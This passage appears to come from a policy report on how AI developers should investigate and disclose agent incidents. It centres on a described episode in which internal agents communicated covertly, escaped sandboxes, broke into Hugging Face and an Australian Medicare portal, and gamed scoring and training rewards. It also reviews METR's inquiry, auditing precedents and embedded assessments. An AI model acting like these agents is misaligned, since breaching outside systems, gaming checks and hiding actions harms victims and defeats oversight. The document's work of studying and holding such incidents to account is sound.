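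A developer's interest can also affect which period and data an inquiry covers. An inquiry that starts on the day of a break-in will tend to make the break-in look sudden. OpenAI had METR's inquiry start on June 26, when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software server. That date is defensible for studying a break-in, but it leaves out the weeks in which staff received their first warning. It is also hard for outsiders to judge a search that finds nothing. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government website, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is reassuring only if the search would have caught such a breach. Anthropic could test this by running the same search on transcripts with known breaches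 and publishing the share it finds.

OpenAI and METR explain the attack on Hugging Face differently. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to test tasks, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the secret code, or "flag", that proved a task complete. They didn't submit it because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The difference matters because a developer can respond to stolen answers by moving them somewhere safer, but if agents are learning to deceive whoever checks their work, the problem extends to every test the developer runs. OpenAI does report attempts to trick the scorer, but it gives more prominence to the milder motive of stealing answers.

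The choice of questions also matters. At OpenAI's request, METR added a question about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. This was worth asking, and the answer was yes. But the agreed list did not include a question about whether decisions by OpenAI's staff had contributed.

Finally, a reader has to judge the wording. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders" who handled the July 5 response. Responders had identified the board on June 27, so OpenAI could also have truthfully written that the company knew about the board but its leaders did not. That wording would have pointed to a failure to pass information on, whereas OpenAI's makes the board sound hard to see. OpenAI is similarly careful in describing a different internal model, whose agents regained administrator access to the server on July 19. It notes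 that this model belongs to the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The difference may be important, but pointing it out also protects a coming release, so a reader should want to see how Astra behaves in the same test.

### The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors

The strongest experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the regulator, starting in 2009, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

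They divided 473 plants at random between the existing system and a new one, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

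Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). The re-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Those who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than their character. Emissions from plants in the new system also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions vary). Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, because truthful reports gave them a reason to clean up.

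The comparison with AI is imperfect. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks. Many of the false readings were probably deliberate, so it also does not show how well the same measures work against honest bias. Gujarat also had a numerical pollution limit and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it.

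Re-checks would work best on the parts of an AI investigation that someone can count or date, such as how many agents took part or when staff first saw a warning. They would work less well on whether an incident was an outlier, because no instrument can measure that the way a technician can re-measure smoke. Assigning investigators at random would also be harder, because few organisations can analyse a thousand long transcripts and they all depend on the same few developers for access. A regulator could still choose the investigator from a short list and pay it from a central fund, which would deny developers the powers of choice and payment that Gujarat's plants held over their auditors.

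### The warnings before the July break-in

OpenAI's staff had three chances to recognise what the agents were doing before the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11.

| Date | Who saw the signal | What they saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone else |
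| June 27 | Incident responders and on-call staff | A port sweep (systematic probing for open entry points), traced to a hacking test whose agents used the software server as a message board and a route through the network | The test could continue |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders and the leaders of detection and response | An administrator-level takeover of the same server | Take it offline, rebuild it and block the known routes; tests resumed on July 7 |

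Each decision looks more reasonable alone than in sequence. A port sweep during a hacking test may just mean the test is working. In July the responders repaired the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog, the maker of the server's software. But they treated the problem as a server flaw, while the agents kept searching for any way out. Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's data began, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

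Stopping the test would have meant losing computing time and getting the results later. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, so nothing published shows that this influenced them. A two-line note of their reasons, written on June 27, would have shown whether it did, and would have protected the staff if those reasons were good.

OpenAI concludes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An alert looks more important once everyone knows what followed, so to judge how serious the mistake was, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received in those weeks. OpenAI does not give that number. Overlooking three signals among 500 would be much less serious than overlooking three among five. However, the responders on June 27 identified the message board and the agents' movement through the network at the time,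 without hindsight. A more accurate conclusion would be that staff recognised the behaviour but misjudged what it meant.

OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR could not check this because safeguards were outside its remit. An earlier alert would have helped only if it had led someone to stop the test, and the alert of June 27 did not.

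### Testing the "outlier" explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to an "outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events it names are impossible tasks in ExploitGym (the hacking test), the models' persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. If this is right, repairing the test and closing the message board would remove most of the danger, but if the July incident was a severe case of something common, OpenAI has to change how it trains its models.

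The evidence that impossible tasks played a part is strong. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Such tasks are also hard to call rare, since they were more than a fifth of the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible.

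OpenAI contributed to the other two conditions. It trained the research model to be persistent. Its review of past training runs found that agents had, in rare cases, learned to communicate through improvised channels. The review also found that training then reinforced the habit, which grew more serious during one run.

The three conditions were also linked. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had worked longer. An impossible task therefore made the other two conditions more likely, and the combination was less of a coincidence than "confluence" suggests. If each condition occurred independently in a tenth of runs, all three would coincide in one run in a thousand, but conditions linked in this way would coincide more often.

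Similar conduct had already occurred outside ExploitGym. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to break through the software server to reach files it could not open. Later that month, agents in an unrelated project used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack, which makes it better evidence of a general tendency. In another training exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time, and earned a reward. In a footnote to its investigation, METR adds that several researchers described a general tendency among the models to set up unauthorised message boards, and that agents from other companies had done the same.

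Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and non-public information to METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, according to The Decoder. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 cases gathered for that report and since. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely.

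The catalogue is good evidence that such behaviour occurs at more than one company, but it cannot show how often, because METR gives no total number of runs. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, from which it picked those it found most interesting. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 are all the incidents METR found described in sufficient detail in public documents, 21 of them in Anthropic's published accounts of its models and three in an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will therefore look worse, so the catalogue cannot be used to rank developers. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

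The catalogue supports OpenAI in one respect. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and its summary describes nothing like hundreds of agents attacking another company together. The July incident was exceptional in its scale and consequences, but not in the underlying behaviour of getting round a barrier when the permitted route fails.

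Later events have further weakened the outlier explanation. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its misaligned agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's security team had recorded one of these incidents, a break-in at an Australian government website, two weeks before the company published its "outlier" explanation. The people who wrote the report may not have known about the break-in. METR could not have corrected them, because its agreed scope excluded whether the events of July were part of a broader pattern.

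### The Medicare portal and the decision to wait

On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released in November. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

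OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after a review covering billions of past runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, at least 29 days after the team recorded the break-in and 83 days after it happened. The notice went to an email address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

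Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. KBC also quotes him as saying that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to contact. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he apologised, called the response "not good enough", and accepted that it is better to inform the victim even with partial information.

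Wanting more facts can justify delaying an explanation, but it is a poor reason to delay a warning. To fix the vulnerability, Services Australia needed to know which system the agent had entered, when, and how, but not why. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, so probably nobody in the Australian government knew about the problem while OpenAI waited and the portal stayed open.

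The email's wording may have made the delay worse. It reported a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. Companies use similar language to report bugs in someone else's product, which OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers. Such a report does the owner a favour, and a public inbox is a reasonable place to send it. But here OpenAI's own agent had used the bug to get in, and the email would probably have reached a minister sooner if it had opened by saying so.

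The government's first assessment was mild too. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low", and a briefing for the minister on September 18 repeated the rating and identified no regulatory implications. The same day, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19. If impact means damage to patients' data, "low" was a fair rating. But an agency that left a portal insecure also has a reason to see the break-in as minor, so a developer should not treat the agency's rating as a neutral check on the developer's own assessment.

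OpenAI has since changed its rule and now notifies those affected before it fully understands what happened. Kwon said the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. The rule also needs to name a person who must be told by telephone when the victim is a public body.

### What the developer can fairly say

Outsiders make mistakes that the developer's staff would not. Until its third visit to OpenAI, METR thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. An outsider reading the transcripts could also have believed, as the agents did, that a scorer was checking for cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, but only someone familiar with the test's configuration would know that.

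Early accounts are often wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the details as "still coming in piecemeal" after OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first announcement. The Decoder's early account, based on what was then public, said that the incident began on July 9 and that the agents' goal was to steal solutions. OpenAI later said the agents regained internet access on July 8, and METR revised the account of the motive. A company that had announced a definite cause in July might have had to withdraw it. This is a good reason to label early conclusions as provisional, but it does not justify withholding facts that are already certain.

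OpenAI also published findings against itself, disclosing the ignored warnings and admitting that its own training had rewarded some of the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and earned full credit. The Next Web called the finding about training the most uncomfortable in the report. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided more data.

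These are substantial points in its favour. But OpenAI discloses more about its agents' reasoning than about its staff's. It describes the technical events almost hour by hour without giving a reason for the decision of June 27. The company says that its report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its response to alignment incidents separately. It has not yet published that review.

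### Rules for writing findings

The unit can make the developer's interests harder to act on, but it cannot remove them. Each of these rules addresses a different point at which those interests can affect how evidence is interpreted.

1. Fix the severity criteria in advance. This limits the developer's freedom to decide afterwards what counts as an incident and how bad it was. The criteria should cover what the agent did as well as the harm that followed. OpenAI is developing triggers of this kind, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The events of late May would have met both. It also now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Nobody should be able to change the criteria while a case is open.

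2. Keep observation apart from inference. An observation is something another reader could confirm from a named record, such as the time of an alert. An inference is what the writer concludes from it. Separating them makes it harder for a favourable reading to pass as a fact, and it allows the developer to release observations early while it works on the explanation. The choice of observations can still mislead, so the finding should state the period and the records that the unit searched.

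3. Rank the rival explanations. The list should include at least one that involves a decision by management, and it should name the evidence that would change the order. Suppose an analyst thinks it three times as likely that an incident was an outlier as that it was part of a pattern. A search then turns up evidence ten times as likely to appear if there is a pattern. The odds of an outlier fall from 3 to 1 to 3 to 10, a probability of about 23%. Real analysts can seldom supply exact numbers, but writing down rough ones makes it obvious when a conclusion has not moved with the evidence.

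4. Preserve dissent. Each analyst should record a conclusion before the group meets, because people often adjust their views once they know what a senior colleague thinks. The unit should keep these notes and publish any serious disagreement with the finding. Without this rule, editing can turn a divided investigation into a unanimous one. It does little good if everyone in the room has the same interest.

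5. Let someone else choose a second reader. The regulator or the non-executive directors should select and pay this person, as the central fund did in Gujarat. The second reader needs the raw records and the right to extend the dates and add questions, or they will only be checking the answer to a question that the developer picked. They should also use a different company's AI model. METR had to analyse the July transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. Another company's model will have faults of its own, but it is less likely to share the same ones.

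Suppose an investigator gives the unit this draft finding: "The incident was an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents." The unit could use facts that OpenAI and METR have published to rewrite it as follows. The confidence level and the dissent are invented.

Agents in a hacking test communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among them. Agents had used a similar board in other work since May. Staff saw this in late May and again on June 27, when they let the test continue. The analysts infer with high confidence that impossible tasks made the break-in more likely. These tasks do not fully explain it, because agents behaved in similar ways outside this test. The analysts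 rank three explanations from most to least likely: (a) training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, and this test gave them many; (b) decisions to continue on June 27 and resume on July 7 allowed a known behaviour to reach another company; and (c) an unusual combination of conditions, unlikely to recur, caused the behaviour. Explanations (a) and (b) may both be true, though one of the four analysts ranks (c) first because no earlier case involved coordination on this scale. Explanation (c) would move up if a count of similar behaviour in all runs since November 2025, by type of task, showed that nearly all of it came from this test.

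If management accepts the draft, it can repair the test and close the case. The rewritten version also requires management to examine its training and explain two decisions by its own staff.

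## Sharing evidence with investigators and outside assessors

Such a finding still rests on records that only the company holds. Outsiders can test it if they know which records exist, can read them, and can question the people who made them. The unit can help outsiders do this or obstruct them.

### The unit as go-between

Each outside investigator should have one contact in the unit. Otherwise the police may collect logs from the security team while researchers get transcripts from the team that trained the model, and nobody will notice if the two sets disagree. But an investigator who relies on one contact may see only what that contact thinks of showing. The contact should therefore arrange and record access, but investigators should remain free to approach any employee directly.

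On the first day, the contact should hand over an evidence index listing everything the unit holds on the incident and everything it knows to be missing. Each entry needs a number, a short description, the dates covered, the item's hash, and the names of any outsiders who already have the item. METR began work at OpenAI on July 29 with about 285 transcripts and received the much larger set only on its third visit, in mid-August. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same series of tests. An index would have included that total and marked the 285 transcripts as a selection, so METR could have asked about the rest on its first evening.

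Investigators can read the most sensitive material in a secure room at the developer's offices, like the one proposed for internal auditors. The room also needs enough computing power. METR's analysis tools could at first process 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute, a limit that OpenAI raised to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, reading them all once would take two hours and 42 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. A dozen searches of the full set would take more than 32 hours at the first limit, which is most of a two-day visit. OpenAI's filters against hacking requests also hindered the analysis until the company gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. The unit should test the room with a sample of the real evidence before anyone arrives.

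Interviews should take place without managers present, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a decision in front of the person who made it. Some employees will want someone with them. The rules for US air accident investigations allow a witness to choose one representative, who may not answer for the witness. A lawyer for the developer is a poor choice, since that lawyer represents the company. The unit should also tell staff in writing that they may speak to the investigator and what they may discuss.

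The unit should log every refusal and redaction, with the date, the request, the reason, the name of the person who decided, and any substitute offered. For example, an entry might read: "August 3. Request to query the research model. Refused by the head of security because the model is encrypted. No substitute offered." One such refusal may be reasonable, but twenty concerning the same team would interest a regulator, and only a log makes that pattern visible. The board safety committee should receive the log every week during an investigation, and the investigator should be free to publish it once the unit has removed details that would help an attacker.

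### Who is asking

The unit's duties to an outsider depend on whether that outsider is a public authority, an assessor under contract, or a victim of the incident.

A public authority with legal powers can demand evidence and punish a company that destroys it. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI was one such demand, and in November California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Once a state sues, the company's lawyers will run its response, and the unit's job is to make sure the company hands over everything the order covers and states plainly what no longer exists. But an authority can compel only what it knows to ask for, and it may not have staff who can read a million-token transcript.

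An assessor under contract can bring the right expertise within days, but it sees only what the agreement allows. If the developer refuses a request, the assessor can complain, publish the complaint if the contract permits, or leave.

A victim needs less evidence but needs it sooner. Hugging Face had to know which credentials the agents had used, which machines they had entered, and when, so that it could lock them out. Other victims may not know they have been affected. The Decoder reports that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. METR describes another case, in which a hack had left open a computer that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and agents ran code on it. The person renting it had no reason to suspect an AI developer's internal test. The unit should send such people the facts they need to protect themselves before they ask,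 and should not ask them to promise not to sue.

When requests compete for the same few staff, those that help victims make repairs should come first, because the victims' losses may still be growing. Requests with legal deadlines come next. An assessor can usually wait a few days, as long as the unit has already secured the evidence. A victim that later sues becomes an opponent, and its new requests will go through lawyers, but the unit should still send it any security warning it would have sent before the lawsuit.

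### The METR and Redwood inquiry as an agreement

The most fully documented agreement of this kind followed the July incident. METR and OpenAI settled the terms on July 29, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and the investigators arrived that evening.

The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part and what they were for, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether copies of the models worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. This left out of scope how far the intrusion had spread, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how good the company's own investigation was.

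OpenAI first offered METR's team two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free computing credits. The team spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted the model.

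The publication terms let METR describe the scope and terms of the work in general language and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR replaced others with labeled paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

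The parties agreed on a redaction statement at the top of the report to warn readers about such cuts. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes a cut. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe the gap, the statement would have had to say so. This lets an investigator signal that something is missing without revealing what it is. But it depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and a researcher with a different theory of the incident might think that the missing details of the model's training matter a great deal.

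The redaction statement also does not cover METR's own changes. After OpenAI gave feedback on the draft, METR corrected errors and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Most authors would do the same after careful feedback, but this feedback came from the subject of the investigation. Giving the board safety committee the first draft would let someone check later whether the edits had softened the report.

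METR defends the arrangement, saying it is very valuable to bring in outsiders while the company is still working out what happened. It notes that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during an unusually busy period, and it calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But it also admits that its need for developers' goodwill affected its editing and redaction.

Critics see that admission as the central problem. They argue that a company that can redact the report, end the visit and decline to invite the same people next time has power over investigators even if it never threatens them. They also object that the dates covered excluded the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) suggests that the study was incomplete, noting that the team delegated much of its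 analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, who wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The critics are right that these terms fall short of what "independent" means in most industries, but the report still has value. METR published an account of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's, described the gaps in its own data, and disclosed the terms that restricted it. A compliant investigator would have done little of this. METR's freedom was limited to studying the agents, however. The agreement included no questions about what OpenAI's managers knew and decided, so the lack of findings on that subject should not reassure anyone.

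### METR's proposal for investigations

On July 28, the day before it reached the agreement, METR published a proposal that asked for much more than the agreement provided. Under the proposal, independent researchers would lead investigations after serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

| What METR proposed | What the July inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
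| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them supplied on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes, called ablation tests | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
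| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The proposal separates what an agent did from why it had learned to do it. Investigators can often read what it did from transcripts, but finding out why requires experiments. An ablation test, for example, may mean training the model again, which can be very expensive if the model is large. A developer could fairly refuse to repeat a whole training run for every incident, but it has a weaker case for refusing a search of its training records, which uses data it already has.

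METR accepted that narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner, and its own work in July was an inquiry of this kind. A short inquiry into events should come first, followed by a longer one into causes. The unit should get the developer to commit to the longer inquiry before the short one begins, because interest fades quickly once a report is out.

### How air accident investigators use the manufacturer

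The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US, has a similar difficulty. It needs the manufacturer's engineers to help it understand a crashed aircraft, but the manufacturer may be to blame for the crash. Its regulations (49 CFR Part 831) therefore let the manufacturer join the investigation as a "party" under the investigator's control.

A party to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation must have employees, activities or products involved in the accident and be able to supply qualified technical staff. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part. A party's representatives help NTSB staff examine the wreckage and records, and they must follow the investigator's instructions. A party cannot send its lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. The NTSB can suspend or remove a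 party that withholds information.

After the fact-finding, each party may submit proposed findings, including what it thinks caused the accident. The NTSB's staff then write the analysis, and its board members decide on the probable cause. The manufacturer can therefore argue its case under its own name, but it does not edit the NTSB's report.

The NTSB can also inspect and copy records and issue subpoenas. In return, companies get some legal protection. The board does not decide who is liable, and federal law prevents anyone from using its final report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Investigators' factual reports do not have this protection, so victims can still use the facts.

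On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing was a party to the investigation, but two months later the NTSB's chair told the Senate that the company had still not provided the names of the staff who had worked on such panels. Boeing could find no record of the crucial work on the panel, and it had recorded over the security footage. In June, Boeing gave reporters unreleased details of the investigation. The NTSB responded by cutting off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering, which protected the investigation from further leaks. Boeing also lost the right to question other participants at the public hearing.

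If the July inquiry had followed these rules, a public investigator would have taken METR's place and set the dates and questions. OpenAI would have supplied engineers to explain the logs and could have published its "outlier" explanation as a party's submission. Hugging Face could also have joined, because its systems were involved.

The NTSB can take a flight recorder to its own laboratory, but the evidence from an AI incident stays on the developer's machines and may include weights too dangerous to move. A public investigator would have to work inside the developer's secure room, so control over that room and its records matters much more. The NTSB's system also gives manufacturers a closer view of an investigation than victims' families get, because people who represent claimants cannot take part. The system needs an agency with its own experts, and no US agency plays this role for AI.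 For now, a developer can copy only the parts that it can bind itself to, such as leaving the analysis to the investigator and publishing its objections separately.

### Legal privilege

Companies often cite trade secrets and security when they refuse to give evidence to an assessor. In court, their main reason for withholding it is likely to be legal privilege.

In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, and it can extend to the work of experts the lawyers hire. An opponent can sometimes overcome work-product protection by showing a substantial need for material it cannot get elsewhere.

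Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that a company may withhold what an employee told its lawyer, but the employee must still answer questions about what happened. Similarly, a log showing that an agent read a password at 14:02 is not privileged, even if someone emails it to a lawyer. The lawyer's memo on whether the company is liable for the agent's action is probably privileged.

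Companies often hire forensic experts through their law firms after a breach, partly to keep the experts' report confidential. Capital One, a US bank, tried this after a hacker obtained data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to respond to such incidents. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed another agreement for Mandiant to do the same kind of work at the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for the report.

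In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the hack of the bank, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The court concluded that Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even without the prospect of litigation. The bank needed to know how the hacker had got in whether or not anyone sued, Mandiant's services matched those in its earlier contract with the bank, and the first payments came from a retainer that the bank had classed as a business expense. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant, which suggested that it was a business document.

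The retailer Target had more success by separating the two kinds of work. After its 2013 data breach, one team from Verizon carried out an ordinary investigation and another helped Target's lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015, a federal court let Target withhold most of the second team's material, noting that the plaintiffs could get the facts from elsewhere. This approach requires two investigations that are really separate, however. In 2021, a court rejected a similar claim by Clark Hill, a law firm that had been hacked, because its supposed ordinary investigation had produced no comparable findings.

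According to OpenAI's report on the July incident, the company retained outside experts to assist its lawyers. This is normal practice and does not show that the company is hiding anything. But if the lawyers control the only full factual account of what happened, a court may have to decide, perhaps years later, who can read it.

The unit can avoid this by producing the factual account itself:

- The unit commissions its own forensic work, under a contract signed before any incident and paid from its own budget. Nobody needs to pretend that the work is legal advice.
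- Its report contains the timeline, the records behind each entry, the methods used and the gaps. It says nothing about negligence, contracts or likely damages.
- Lawyers who want their own experts hire a different team. They may use the unit's evidence, but they keep their conclusions in separate files.
- Lawyers may point out factual errors or privileged passages in the unit's draft. They may not rewrite it, and the refusal log records anything they remove.

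This creates a clear account of the company's failures that its opponents can use, and its lawyers will object to that. Engineers who know about the risk may also write more cautiously. The Capital One ruling weakens the lawyers' objection, because the company may have to hand over a report even if its lawyers received it first. A legislature could weaken the objection further by copying the NTSB's compromise, which would keep the unit's analysis of causes out of lawsuits for damages but leave the facts available to anyone the incident harmed.

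In many US courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a regulator or an assessor can no longer withhold it from opponents in private lawsuits. This is another reason to keep legal opinions out of the factual report. The unit can then share the report widely without asking the lawyers each time what legal protection the company might lose.

### The embedded assessments of autumn 2026

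An investigator who arrives after an incident has to learn the company's systems quickly. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to its systems, could learn them beforehand.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. In October METR specified that, to test unreleased models, it wanted access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including to training code, Mother Jones reports.

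OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three test AI models and their developers' safeguards. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table sets out the terms mainly as OpenAI and the assessors have described them, with some gaps filled from press reports.

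| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls; six people for four months | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | No interviews reported | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience |
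| Internal messages | No Slack access | No Slack access | No Slack access | No Slack access |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, and saved versions from training | Saved versions from the chosen run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model, with raw reasoning | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI removes confidential information |
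| Publication | Two public reports | Findings after redaction | A public report without results on internal-only models; the full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee | Findings published as the work goes on |

These projects are useful. Apollo, for example, will test whether training has encouraged models to work against their developer and whether anyone would notice if they did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI's redactions weaken the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo may say so. This improves on the single redaction statement in the METR inquiry because readers can learn which conclusions the redactions affected.

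But the assessors have much less access than employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. These limits would have mattered in July, because the messages between on-call staff on June 27 may hold the best evidence of why the test went on, and an assessor confined to models and test results would not see them.

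If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This check is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken, or may describe a system that changed last month. But it gives OpenAI some control over which testimony about it gets published, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. It would be better if the unit confirmed the information, because it has the records and no product to defend, and if it had to answer within a fixed time.

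According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk, or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data could look bad. An outsider can't easily tell which reason led to a refusal, since a damaging record from a training run will nearly always contain intellectual property. A log of refusals that the board safety committee can compare with the original records would make the promise easier to check.

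Transluce accepted the most serious restriction on publication. It may study at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about released models, even though an internal-only model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will see all the results, so they could still change what OpenAI does. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It has the clearest route for disputes, which go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the committee. Transluce may also approach the committee directly.

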